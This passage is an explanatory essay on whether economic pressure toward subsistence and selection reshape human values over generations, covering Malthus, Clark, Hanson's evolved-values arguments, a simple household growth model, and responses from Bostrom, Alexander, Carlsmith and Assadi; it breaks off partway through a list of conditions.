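# Whether economic pressure toward subsistence shapes the long-run drift of human values

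## The question and the concepts behind it

Human values change over the generations, and scarcity may be one of the causes. Some economists and philosophers think that when incomes fall to the level at which a population just replaces itself, the values that last are those that help their holders leave successors, whether or not people today would admire those values. Others think that scarcity works differently, or that it need not return. In *Evolved Preferences*, a short e-mail, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) asked whether our descendants will want what we want, or whether evolutionary pressure will change the distribution of values among them.

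Someone with a large fortune who spends a third of their income every year on restoring old churches still eats well, still sees a doctor, and has children who are no more likely to die young. A family of farm labourers may earn just enough to buy the food, fuel and shelter needed to bring two children to adulthood. If that family gives a third of its wages to repair the church roof, it may well bring up only one child, or none. The parents can hold to their ideal for life, as the rich person can, but they may leave no children to hold it after them.

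Hanson, in *This is the Dream Time* (2009), describes modern wealth as a buffer of this kind, which lets people live long, happy lives while acting on values that are not adaptive. A trait is adaptive, in a technical sense that implies no praise, if it tends to increase the share of later populations that carries it. What happens to values like the church-restorer's over many generations if the buffer disappears?

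### The Malthusian mechanism

The main reason to think that prosperity might not last comes from Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Malthus imagined a country with just enough food to support its seven million people in comfort. Population grows before the food supply does, so the same food must feed seven and a half or eight million. More labourers compete for the same work, so wages fall while food prices rise. The poor put off marriage because they cannot afford families, and population stops growing. Meanwhile labour is cheap, so farmers hire more of it, plough new land and manure the old, until food per head returns to its original level. Then people marry more freely and the cycle repeats.

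In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reduces the mechanism to three assumptions: birth rates rise with material living standards, death rates fall with them, and living standards fall as population grows. If *b(y)* and *d(y)* are the birth and death rates at income per head *y*, population grows at the rate *b(y) − d(y)*, and subsistence is the income *y\** at which *b(y\*) = d(y\*)*.

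When income per head is above *y\**, births exceed deaths, and the growing population pushes income per head down until it reaches *y\**. When income per head is below *y\**, deaths exceed births, and income per head rises to *y\** as the population shrinks.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that more people means less for each. Clark bases this on diminishing returns on land. A farmer alone on fifty acres does best to let cattle or sheep roam and cull them now and then. With a second worker the farm can also keep milk cows, with several more it can grow grain, and with many more it can become a garden hoed by hand. Each added worker raises output by less than the one before, so output per worker falls. In *Malthusian Myopia*, Bryan Caplan accepts this for the short run, citing Clark's evidence that living standards for the survivors roughly doubled when plagues halved England's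 population, but he disputes it for the long run. If he is right, a growing population need not stay poor.

The model's definition of *y\** does not include technology, so a better plough raises incomes only for a while. The population then grows until more people live at the old income. Anything that raises the death rate at a given income, such as war or bad sanitation, makes the survivors richer, and peace and clean water have the opposite effect. As evidence that some such force was at work, Clark points to how slowly the population grew before 1800. He estimates that the average woman had 2.005 children who survived to adulthood.

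A Malthusian condition is a state in which population grows as fast as resources allow, so that average income stays near subsistence. Subsistence here means the income at which a population just replaces itself, so people living at subsistence need not be hungry. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so on Clark's definition its people lived at subsistence both times. Yet an unskilled farm labourer earned the equivalent of eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine in 1650, when two pounds would have kept him fit for work. Disease and customs about marriage and childbearing set the level of subsistence income. According to *The Malthusian Trap*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, Malthus allowed for this in his second edition, letting subsistence income differ between countries while keeping the feedback that returns each country to its own level.

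*What is "subsistence"?* (2009), a blog post replying to Hanson, uses the word for whatever a being needs to survive, and points out that this depends on how long the being has to last. A person needs air to survive the next few minutes, but a mind that intends to outlive the Sun needs an enormous and secure supply of energy, so its subsistence might look luxurious to us.

So a population can be well fed and still have no slack, if slack means resources beyond what an agent needs to survive *and* to keep pace with rivals. The labourer of 1400 could have given several pounds of wheat a day to the church without starving. Whether he could have done so without falling behind depends on what his neighbours did with their wheat, and on how much having more wheat increased the number of surviving children.

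### How selection could act on values

Malthus's mechanism explains how many people there are and how well they live, but not what they want. A further process is needed to explain how poverty could change values. The usual candidate is selection, in which a population changes because some heritable traits lead to more successors than others.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard list of conditions for evolution by natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. For values, this means that people want different things, that what they want affects how many successors they leave, and that those successors tend to want the same things. Selection should change a population's values if all three conditions hold, but not otherwise.

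Lewontin's conditions require no particular kind of inheritance, and he says explicitly that it may be cultural. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) notes that lists of conditions like his matter in debates about extending evolutionary ideas to cultural change. Values could pass on through genes that shape temperament, through upbringing, or through imitation of people outside the family. A celibate order, for example, can outlast its neighbours if it recruits well. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could also pass on their values by being copied, and a faithful copy of a whole mind would preserve its values more reliably than human parents can pass on theirs.

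A simple calculation shows how much the spread of a value depends on whether children inherit it from their parents. In a hypothetical population, half the households are devout and half are thrifty, and people marry only their own kind. Devout couples raise an average of two children to adulthood, and thrifty couples raise 2.2. If every child keeps the parents' values, about one household in twelve is devout after twenty-five generations. But if one thrifty child in ten grows up devout, a thrifty couple raises an average of only 1.98 thrifty children, slightly fewer than the two devout children a devout couple raises.

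Selection does not require scarcity. Nobody in that example went hungry, and Lewontin makes the same point with two strains of bacteria, which are still under selection if one divides faster, even when they have more broth than they can use. This complicates any claim that subsistence is what changes values, but scarcity can still matter in two ways. When there is land for everyone, the devout households keep their numbers while their share falls, but when the total population is fixed, any gain for the thrifty also reduces the number of devout. Scarcity may also widen the difference in how many surviving children the two groups have. A tithe that does not affect how many children survive in a comfortable family could mean one fewer in a poor family.

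The word "drift" has two senses that are often confused. Value drift, in the broad sense, is cumulative change in what a population values over generations, whatever causes it. Selection is one source of this change. Random drift is the part that comes from chance or copying error, as when a village loses a custom because the three families who kept it happened to die out, or when a pupil misunderstands the teacher. Unlike selection, random drift has no preferred direction.

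Hanson uses "cultural drift" in another sense, to mean the movement of norms away from adaptive ones where selection between cultures is weak. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written fifteen years after his essay on the dream time, he connects the two ideas and says he had already noticed how far cultural variety and selection pressure had fallen, but had not thought through the consequences. Cultural drift in this sense need not be random. His essay *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* suggests that weak selection has let people slide back toward the habits and attitudes of foragers, which our genes make more natural to us than those of farmers.

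### Constraint, learning and selection

Scarcity can also affect how people live in ways other than selection. Suppose the poor households of some district never give to the church. There are at least three explanations, with very different implications for the long run.

One is constraint, where the households want to give but cannot. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson distinguishes what we want from what we must accommodate. The rich can attend mostly to their wants, while the poor have to attend to what the world imposes. He gives an example from his book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of emulations or "ems", digital minds made by copying the working structure of particular human brains. He says that because he assumes ems are poor, he could tell readers a lot about their lives without knowing what they want. People with quite different values act alike when they have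 only a few options.

Another explanation is that the households do not give because their members grew up poor and never learned to care about churches. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) objects to the habit in economics of taking preferences as given. He argues that people learn most of their preferences, partly from innate drives such as hunger and pain but much more from the speech and example of their culture. Scarcity could shape preferences in either way, since a child may learn from hunger or from what anxious parents praise and forbid.

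The last explanation is selection. There used to be generous families in the district, and they left fewer successors.

Constraint changes how people act on their values but not the values themselves. Learning changes what a person comes to want. Selection changes the mix of people, so a population's values can shift even if no individual's do. One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would happen if the district became rich. If constraint was the cause of low giving, giving should resume almost at once. If learning was the cause, the adults might stay tight-fisted while children who grow up in comfort turn out differently. If selection was the cause, even the children of the newly rich should give little until some other pressure or influence shifts them.

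In practice, constraint, learning and selection are linked. If parents are too poor to give to others for thirty years, their children cannot learn giving by copying them, so a constraint on one generation shapes what the next one learns. Selection can then act on what passes from parent to child. Still, evidence for one of these processes is not evidence for the others. Poor people may behave alike without wanting the same things, and even if they do want the same things, selection under scarcity may not be the reason.

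### What "general and flexible" can mean

Some who expect selection to reshape values also say it would favour general and flexible aims over particular tastes and ideals. The phrase "general and flexible" covers at least three different properties.

The first concept is abstraction. An abstract aim is one that its holder can state once and apply in many situations, such as wealth or number of descendants. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson argues that evolution selects for creatures that behave, in the environments where they evolved, roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. A creature can behave this way while wanting only food, sex and the company of children. Hanson also predicted that, with enough further evolution, our descendants would know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. He has since partly retreated. In *More On Evolved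 Values*, he suggests that the abstract wish may exist somewhere in the agent, while the conscious mind, which he compares to a press secretary, professes whatever values make a good impression. People might therefore have an abstract aim without naming it among the things they care about.

Being flexible about substitutes is different from having an abstract aim. When wheat runs short, a labourer who will eat rye, oats or beans is better off than one who must have wheaten bread. Neither has an abstract aim; the flexible labourer has many concrete tastes and insists on none of them. But someone with a perfectly abstract aim, such as wanting descendants and nothing else, can be rigid, because they will use any means to have descendants but will accept nothing in their place.

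Some preferences shift with conditions. Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* that humans evolved to put more time and energy into leisure, charity, morals and patriotism when times are good, because allies and reputation are among the few things gained in good years that last into bad ones. On this account, a person may care a great deal about charity in a good decade and much less in a bad one, yet never be willing to trade it for something else while they care about it. The disposition might be old and stable even though the wants it produces come and go. To anyone who watched only one bad decade, the temporary decline would look like a permanent loss of the value.

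An argument that selection favours one of these properties needs extra steps to apply to the other two, and writers on the subject do not always say which property they mean.

Hanson expects most of our distant descendants to live near subsistence, where selection will favour general and flexible values over particular ideals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that such competition could remove much of what makes life worth living. Millidge replies that competition among many agents produced human cooperation, kindness and the diversity of living things, and could produce something like them again. Others doubt that subsistence will return, either because population growth can stay below economic growth or because a singleton (a single decision-making order able to prevent rivals and set rules for all) could keep it there.

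## The argument that subsistence favours general values

Robin Hanson made his case in parts, through short pieces written over more than two decades. He began his 1997 e-mail by writing that if people like us came to dominate a rich and powerful civilisation, we would probably approve of what they did about space exploration, individual freedom and the preservation of nature, because they would value what we value. He hoped that they would, but was not sure.

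He used two economic models of patience and risk to forecast a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (a Bayesian revises beliefs by the rules of probability). The forecast depends on whether our descendants reproduce sexually, and hardly at all on how poor they are, even though one of the models comes from a paper with "Malthusian" in its title.

### Why wealth would run out, and what it protects

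*This is the Dream Time*, reprinted in the online collection *Our Motives*, brought poverty into the argument. In it, Hanson says that average wealth has risen lately only because income has grown faster than population, and that income cannot keep doing so. If income doubled just once a century, it would double ten thousand times in a million years. That would multiply it by a one followed by about three thousand zeros, whereas the number of atoms in our galaxy is roughly a one followed by seventy zeros.

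Hanson acknowledges that people in rich countries have fewer children, but answers that some groups, such as the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, already grow much faster than their neighbours. He expects groups like these to eventually outgrow the economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it. The arithmetic about atoms is hard to argue with, but it shows only that output must eventually stop growing so fast. Population will catch up with output only if the fast-growing groups keep up their growth for a very long time, and three present-day examples cannot establish that they will.

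Hanson thinks poverty would change beliefs as well as values. Our hunting ancestors held plenty of false beliefs, he says, but these rarely made them much worse off. A hunter can think that thunder is the voice of a spirit and still take shelter from the storm. A rich person today can act for decades on a belief or ideal that does make them worse off, because wealth cushions the loss. Hanson expects our distant descendants to be more like the hunters, with little to spare and behaviour that suits their world. He thinks they will find it hard to believe how few children we had, given what we could afford.

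Hanson lists seven reasons why our era is so prone to harmful delusions, and only two are directly about wealth: it buffers us against the consequences, and humans have long used good years to build up allies and reputation. The other five concern novelty. For example, knowledge changes so fast that anything seems possible, our instincts for showing off no longer fit our surroundings, and professionals supply us with drugs, art and stories far stronger than those our ancestors had. Poverty alone would not stop these things from misleading people. The descendants Hanson describes escape them because they also live in a slowly changing world, where people have already made nearly all the important discoveries. *This is the Dream Time* therefore predicts both less wealth and less novelty, and the drop in novelty could account for a good deal of the return to adaptive behaviour.

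A 2019 follow-up, *Dreamtime Social Games*, describes a faster way for security to change values. When a society feels threatened, people admire those who can deal with the threat, such as hunters in a famine or warriors in a war. When it has felt safe for a long time, they admire beauty, wit, artistic taste and skill at internal politics. Hanson sees this pattern at Versailles, in the Japanese court of *The Tale of Genji* and at Google. He picked these cases himself, and comfortable elites may resemble each other for other reasons. But if he is right, hardship could make people more practical within a generation by changing what they learn to admire, long before selection had much effect. It would also bring back rather specific values, such as admiration for good hunters, rather than an abstract wish for descendants.

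### Small disadvantages over long periods

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that competitive pressure matters more over longer periods. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours must avoid suffocating or falling off a cliff, but can otherwise make art, fall in love and betray their friends, and need not even eat. Someone who cares about the next decade has to work, eat and keep those friends. Similarly, a firm whose costs are slightly too high will probably survive the year but may not survive several decades. A species with a small, lasting disadvantage is less likely to outlive its rival the longer the two compete.

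This matters for the wealthy church-restorer. Poverty makes an ideal a serious disadvantage right away, but over enough time even a tiny disadvantage can be decisive. A rich family whose ideals reduce its descendants by 1% each generation will not notice, but after two hundred generations its line will be less than a seventh the size it would otherwise have been.

Hanson complains that most people who claim to take a long view spend their time debating what they want and assume that somebody will control the competition. He suspects that they mainly want to show their values to their associates. One of his readers offered a kinder explanation, which is that if competition is fierce, the outcome will be much the same whatever we do now, so people who want to make a difference reasonably plan for futures in which competition is mild.

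### The prediction of 2021

The argument is interesting because *On Evolved Values* predicts that our descendants will knowingly and abstractly value having more descendants. Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. The argument no longer relies on poverty at this point, since he says the conclusion holds in any environment that allows for sufficient selection, and for artificial descendants as well as biological ones.

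He argues that if our descendants live among mobs that punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour those who please the mob. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it, and under an autocrat it will favour those who win the autocrat's approval. The behaviour differs in each case, but it is always a means to reproduction. He thinks it matters little whether individuals reproduce separately or whole communities and work teams reproduce as units, because selection would still favour members who value the reproduction of the unit and its parts.

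People who care about other things can reply that their values may spread even if their families do not. Hanson answers with an example. Suppose you are making the colour purple more popular. If wearing purple does not help whatever made you promote it (your temperament, your upbringing, the habits of your group) to reproduce, those causes will dwindle, and in time so will purple. He reasons the same way about generosity. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of their own descendants helps civilisation but also makes bridge-builders rarer. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts now and fewer later. The only escape he sees is to stop evolution, and he thinks the drawbacks of doing so are too great.

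He qualified this the same day, saying that there may be many stable arrangements and that in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction might also serve other values people hold. But he doubts anyone could keep such an arrangement in place for long.

A reader of Hanson's later post *More On Evolved Values* raised a different problem. Nobody would be pleased to have a million children if the children were mindless frogs. To want descendants, you need some idea of what counts as one, and the reader thinks this idea is itself a value that comes before reproduction. Hanson could reply that selection will determine this too, since people who count the wrong things as descendants will waste effort on them. That seems right, but "more descendants" is still an incomplete description of an aim. Two lineages could both want more descendants and disagree about whether the next generation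 should resemble them in body, memory or faith.

### The premises

Put together, the essays support an argument with six premises. The label after each one shows whether it concerns poverty or needs only selection.

1. Where people are free to have as many children as they like, some groups will eventually outgrow the economy, and average income will fall to near subsistence. (Poverty)
2. Near subsistence, anything a household spends on aims that do not help it leave successors costs it successors. (Poverty)
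3. People differ in what they value, their values affect how many successors they leave, and their successors tend to share those values. (Selection only)
4. Nothing halts this process for long enough to matter. (Selection only)
5. Over enough generations, selection leaves minds that behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. (Selection only)
6. Where conditions are diverse and changing, a mind that holds this aim abstractly serves it better than a mind with a bundle of separate habits and desires. (Selection, in a varied environment)

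Someone who rejects both premises about poverty can still reach Hanson's conclusion from the other four. Those two premises strengthen the argument, because poverty can widen the gap in how many successors people with different values leave.

In a comment on *Long Views Are Competitive*, one of Hanson's readers used competition itself to argue against premise 1. The reader argued that a state that kept its population down would have a surplus to spend on power, and would come to dominate states whose people lived at subsistence, as the European empires dominated much of the world between 1650 and 1914. On this view, poor states survive today largely because the great powers have suppressed wars of conquest since 1945. So Hanson needs either a ban on conquest that lasts into an age of general poverty, or a reason why the poorest states would also be the strongest. The objection is good, though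 a larger population also helps a state win wars, and the reader grants that AI and emulations would follow very different rules.

Premise 6 fits awkwardly with *This is the Dream Time*, which describes the future as "slow stable adaptive eons". In a world that hardly changes, well-tuned habits might serve as well as an abstract aim. Hanson could reply that the descendants he describes live in many different places, even if each place changes slowly.

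### Two kinds of household: an illustration

A small model shows what poverty does and does not contribute. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Let *y* be a household's income and *s* the amount it needs to replace itself. Let *c* be what it spends on an ideal that does nothing for reproduction. Each kind of household grows, per generation, at the rate

(*y* − *c* − *s*) / *s*,

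and growth compounds continuously, like interest that a bank adds at every moment. Idealists spend *c* = 0.05*s*, so their ideal costs a twentieth of a subsistence income. Everyone else spends nothing on it.

The difference between the two growth rates is *c*/*s*, or 5 percentage points a generation, whether people are rich or poor, because income cancels out in the subtraction. After *t* generations the ratio of idealists to others is *e*^(−0.05*t*) times its starting value, so it halves in about fourteen generations. If the two groups start out equal in size, idealists are a third of the population by then and about one household in 150 after a hundred generations.

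| Income | Growth of others, per generation | Growth of idealists, per generation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0% | −5% | 5 points |
| 1.05*s* | 5% | 0% | 5 points |
| 2*s* | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 4*s* | 300% | 295% | 5 points |
| 4*s*, if growth stops rising above 3*s* | 200% | 200% | none |

So far this supports Hanson's 2021 claim that selection shapes values in any environment. Income determines whether the number of idealists falls. At twice subsistence they more than double every generation, and anyone who counted only idealists would think the ideal was thriving. Their number falls only when income is below 1.05*s*, as it must eventually be in a Malthusian condition. If half the households are idealists and the total population is constant, income settles at 1.025*s*, the others grow by 2.5% a generation and the idealists shrink by 2.5%. As the idealists disappear, the income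 at which the population replaces itself falls gradually to *s*.

The model can include Hanson's bridge. If the idealists spend their money on bridges that raise everybody's income, both groups grow faster, but the gap stays at 5 points because the others use the bridges without paying for them. For the ideal to survive, the benefits would have to go mainly to the people who pay.

The claim that selection is equally strong at all incomes depends on what the ideal costs and how growth is modelled. If instead each household multiplies once per generation by (*y* − *c*)/*s*, the idealists' relative number falls by a fraction *c*/*y* each generation. That is 5% at subsistence but only 1.25% at four times subsistence, where halving takes about 55 generations. The result is different again for an ideal that takes a fixed share of income, like a tithe, because its cost rises with income.

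The last row of the table changes the result much more. There, extra income raises growth only up to 3*s*, perhaps because parents with that much have all the children they want and can keep them all alive. At *y* = 4*s*, a household that spends 0.05*s* on its ideal still has 3.95*s* left and grows as fast as its neighbours, so there is no selection against the ideal. The household could spend a full *s* on it without growing more slowly.

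Poverty matters to the argument only if extra income stops producing extra successors at some point. If it never stops, idealists lose ground at every income. If it does, people with incomes above that point can hold ideals that cost only money without leaving fewer successors, and a fall in income removes that protection. The 2009 wealth buffer argument depends on this levelling off, which the 2021 argument omits.

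The low birth rates of rich countries suggest that extra income does stop adding successors in real life. In *We Moderns Are Status-Drunk*, a 2021 essay that also appears in *Our Motives*, Hanson guesses at the reason. He proposes that humans evolved to judge their rank by how much they owned, which worked while most societies were about equally poor. Now that everyone is richer, everyone feels like minor nobility. People of high rank could once do well by delaying children to gain more status, because a king or queen might later have a great many. Now most people follow this strategy, but very few become kings or queens. Hanson supports this explanation by noting that it would also account for many other modern trends, including longer lives, less violence, more schooling and lower interest rates. This is weak evidence, because he already knew the trends when he listed them, but the claim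 that extra income stops adding successors does not depend on it.

Even with flat growth above 3*s*, selection still acts on how many children people want, though no longer on how households spend their spare money. Some couples at 4*s* may want eight children while others want one, and since they can all afford eight, their preferences decide how many they have. Wealth of this kind protects the restorer of churches from selection, but not people who prefer small families. The Hutterites in Hanson's example outgrow their neighbours for this sort of reason.

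### Cultural drift in rich societies

Hanson has more recently applied the idea of a buffer to whole cultures, and *Our Big Oops* summarises the argument. For well over a century, the world economy has taken less than twenty years to double, so cultures must adapt to conditions that keep changing. Activists, whom we treat as heroes, push for large cultural changes that mostly have nothing to do with adaptive pressure. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and those to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, because of health, wealth and peace. Differences in fertility still select between them, but that takes centuries.

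Cultural drift is the counterpart of the subsistence argument for rich societies. Non-adaptive values become rare in poverty because they harm the people who hold them, but they can accumulate when a whole society is rich and peaceful enough to hold them with little harm. Hanson reads falling fertility as a sign that they have accumulated.

Hanson gave a talk on cultural drift at the 2024 Manifest conference, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, sets out the steps of his argument. It relies heavily on an analogy with biology. He holds that selection between species has mattered more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. If so, a world with one big culture has lost the more important kind of selection, no matter how much people argue and innovate within it.

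The post then turns to whose problem this is. If the Amish replace the liberal West because they have more children, that is an ordinary result of selection. The losses Hanson lists, such as less innovation and less liberty, are all losses by the standards of the culture being replaced. Hanson replied in the comments that this is what he means. He said that we value things about our culture, as some Romans valued theirs, and should want to prevent its replacement. He added that the fall of a culture this global would probably be widely destructive. The first part of his reply largely concedes the point, because it makes cultural drift a warning to people who hold certain values, who can take it seriously without thinking that adaptive values are better.

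#### Is "adaptive" well defined for a culture?

Another objection is that the meaning of "adaptive" is unclear here. Biologists apply the word to organisms with genes and generations, while a culture can spread by persuasion. If "adaptive" just means good at lasting, then the pre-modern cultures that Hanson calls adaptive were not, because modern culture replaced them. In *Hanging on to the Edges*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle makes a related point about Darwinian theories of culture in general. He says that cultural cases differ greatly from one another and resemble the genetic case to very different degrees. Researchers therefore need a clearly defined population that they can follow through time before they ask about variation and inheritance.

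Hanson replies that biology already has a definition of "adaptive" that does not mention DNA. On such a definition, a trait is adaptive if it makes the lineage that carries it more common over time. This answers the complaint about genes but leaves open whether the lineage consists of people or of norms, and that choice can change whether a trait counts as adaptive. A norm of having few children shrinks the families that follow it, but it may gain more followers through conversion than it loses through lower births.

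Hanson's example of purple contains a better reply, which is that a habit cannot keep spreading if the things that spread it are dying out. But this holds only if the supply of converts runs out, and it might not. Suppose, for illustration, that couples in a fertile culture raise four children each, and that three in ten of those children leave for the mainstream, where couples raise 1.5. Without converts, the mainstream would shrink by a quarter each generation, but with them its share of the total population settles at a little under half for as long as the pattern lasts. If only one child in ten leaves, the share settles at about a sixth. So whether low-fertility values are adaptive depends on how many of their children the Amish and similar groups can keep, which a definition of "adaptive" cannot settle.

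*Abstraction Worsens Drift* gives a reason to doubt Hanson's own 2021 prediction. People learn norms and values from examples, and each person infers a slightly different general rule from them, so abstract values are passed on less accurately than concrete habits. The errors might cancel out if everyone learned from many separate examples, but much of a culture comes from a few famous films, songs and historical events, and a misreading of one of those can spread to everybody. Abstraction might therefore help a mind pursue its aim but also make that aim harder to pass on. An abstract wish for descendants would have to pass reliably from one generation to the next, and on Hanson's account human culture does not transmit values very reliably.

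Hanson is still working on what to do about drift. On his blog, he warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find a way to drive adaptation other than through mass death and fragmentation (Hanson, 2026).

### What people would still profess

Hanson's partial retreat in *More On Evolved Values* concerns what people say they value, not what they pursue. He argues that people declare values to make a good impression, and above all to show who their allies are. For instance, people treat some values as sacred, and sharing a view of what is sacred binds a group together.

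A declared value shows which coalition someone belongs to only if other coalitions declare different values. So Hanson expects stated values to stay varied even after much selection, and he thinks our distant descendants' values will look less alien than he had supposed.

How much this restores depends on whether people have to act on the values they declare. If they don't, they could praise many different ideals while all pursuing descendants with equal single-mindedness. Hanson notes that the more closely others can watch people's conduct, the less it can depart from their professed values without a charge of hypocrisy. In a close-knit village, a family that claims to love the church has to help mend the roof. Near subsistence, it can keep helping only if its fellow believers give enough in return, say by feeding its children through a bad winter. Ideals that attract such help could survive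 in a poor world, and so could the differences between them. The rich man's private passion for old churches would get no such help because it brings him no allies.

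## The argument that competition removes what people value

If only what helps a lineage grow can last, then music, jokes, friendship and even conscious experience are at risk, along with a rich man's passion for old churches. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Nick Bostrom (2004) agrees with Hanson that selection could be this strong, but he counts the result as one of the ways the human world might end.

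### Why past progress is no guarantee

Bostrom gives two reasons not to assume that evolution will keep going well just because it has so far. Single cells gave rise to animals that feel, speak and reason, and in the last few centuries people have become far richer and longer-lived.

We should expect to see a long record of success behind us whether life's prospects are good or terrible, because we could not have observed a failure. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before anyone there could wonder about its history. Everyone who did wonder would live on one of the remaining planets and would look back on a long record of success.

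Even a reliable trend can stop when conditions change. Consciousness and a taste for play may have helped our ancestors leave descendants, but these traits may not help minds that can copy themselves. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution will go badly by default or that it won't.

### Wealth with nobody to enjoy it

In Bostrom's stranger scenario, emulations first make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate the parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts built to a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An emulation may decide it doesn't need to know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module when its accounts are due. It may then rent a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an executive module to scan its goals and run its life. Some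 emulations would rather do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

Competition might leave an economy of modules in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom compares it to a company. A company is more complicated than any of its employees, but most people do not believe it feels anything itself. The society could have enormous wealth and technical skill, with nobody to benefit from them. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, and he would count conscious machines as full replacements.

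The scenario depends on outsourcing mental functions being more efficient than keeping them in one mind. The parts of a mind may have to fit each other so closely that a mind of roughly human size remains the most efficient unit. Bostrom accepts this possibility, and points to the large economic literature on why firms do some things themselves and buy others. But he suspects that human-type minds are the best design only under the limits of human brains, which cannot swap parts or exchange thoughts at high speed. The scenario also assumes that an economy of modules would lack consciousness, which nobody can yet know.

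In his other scenario the workers are conscious, so the argument does not depend on a theory of consciousness. The most competitive life is endless, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Workers who make time for love, sport, philosophy or dancing fall behind.

One objection is that play and art have survived hard competition before. Foragers danced and joked, and peacocks grow cumbersome tails. The usual explanation is that such displays are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can carry the tail, so peahens can trust it as a sign of fitness. Bostrom accepts this explanation but doubts that the need for such displays will do much to preserve play and art in the future. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying do not need mates. Easier ways to prove one's qualities may also replace display. Banks already judge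 borrowers by their financial statements rather than their expensive watches, and a mind that an auditor could inspect directly might not need to write poems to prove its abilities. Some displays also have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, at which competing chiefs destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

Hanson suggests that professed ideals hold allies together. This does not depend on attracting mates, so the first objection does not apply to it. The objection about auditors applies more strongly, because a mind that could prove its loyalty by letting others inspect it would not need to demonstrate that loyalty through acts such as mending a church roof.

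Bostrom also separates two ways that beings who keep their consciousness and hobbies could lose out. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps without their numbers falling, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero, like the well-off idealists in the household model. He calls the second outcome a disaster too, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. That judgement depends on wanting as many good lives as possible. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue somewhere could be content with a small, safe remnant.

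### Trading a value for an advantage

The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the same fear to a much wider audience. In the Bible, people sacrifice children to the god Moloch, and Alexander uses the name for competition that nobody controls. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island full of food, where they lounge about and make art. Within a few generations, rats fill the island. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and its members die at a slightly lower rate than the other rats. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out.

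Alexander generalises from this. Whenever competitors can give up something they value in return for an advantage, those who do so prosper and the rest disappear. Once all the survivors have made the trade, nobody is ahead any longer and the value is gone. He lists four things that currently slow the process:

- spare resources, as on the island before it filled up
- physical limits, such as a slave's need for food and sleep
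- the need to please customers, workers and voters
- coordination through governments, customs and friendships

He expects technology to weaken at least the first three. For example, drugs might reduce the need for sleep, and a firm with robots would not need to please its workers.

The argument assumes that holding a value puts its holder at a disadvantage in the competition and that no rule protects the value. Art disappears from the island because it takes time away from finding food and because rats without art face no penalty. If female rats preferred musicians, the musicians might leave more offspring. If the colony shared food only with rats that came to the concerts, the sect that gave up art would starve. Alexander knows this, since two of his four brakes work by making a value advantageous or by enforcing a rule. Given the premise, the claim that competitors eventually trade away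 every tradable value is almost true by definition, but a proponent still has to show that the premise will hold for art, love or consciousness.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who discusses Alexander in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, treats this as a question of fact. He says the answer depends on how uncompetitive various kinds of goodness are, even in the limit, and how much coordination to expect from minds more intelligent than ours. *Can goodness compete?*, a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, presents "locust-like" values as the hardest case. Agents with these values care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Using resources for almost any other aim is a handicap against them, so the premise about competitive disadvantage is easy to satisfy. The premise about rules remains open, because locusts win only if others let them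 spread.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. The argument is stronger if generosity is spread fairly evenly, because even slightly generous people will shun cheats or vote for a rule. It is weaker if most people are generous but a few are wholly selfish, particularly if those few can multiply quickly.

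### Futures that nobody chose

Neither Bostrom nor Alexander says how likely such a future is. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi offers a way to think about the odds. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether that future is bad. It doesn't cover every future with competition, since people might choose to have markets and elections. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied also counts as chosen.

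Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or become farmers themselves. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it was not a mistake, because nobody was in a position to decide.

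He describes two ways competition could have lasting effects. If technology stops advancing, whatever practices are then most competitive may stay dominant indefinitely. Today, new technology arrives too fast for selection to settle on the best institutions for any one stage. Alternatively, competition could change what decision-makers want. If people later gained control of their future, they would choose it with values that competition had already altered.

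Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A state with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are competitive but unwanted. Human societies have grown steadily larger, which may point towards one, but no state has ever ruled everybody.
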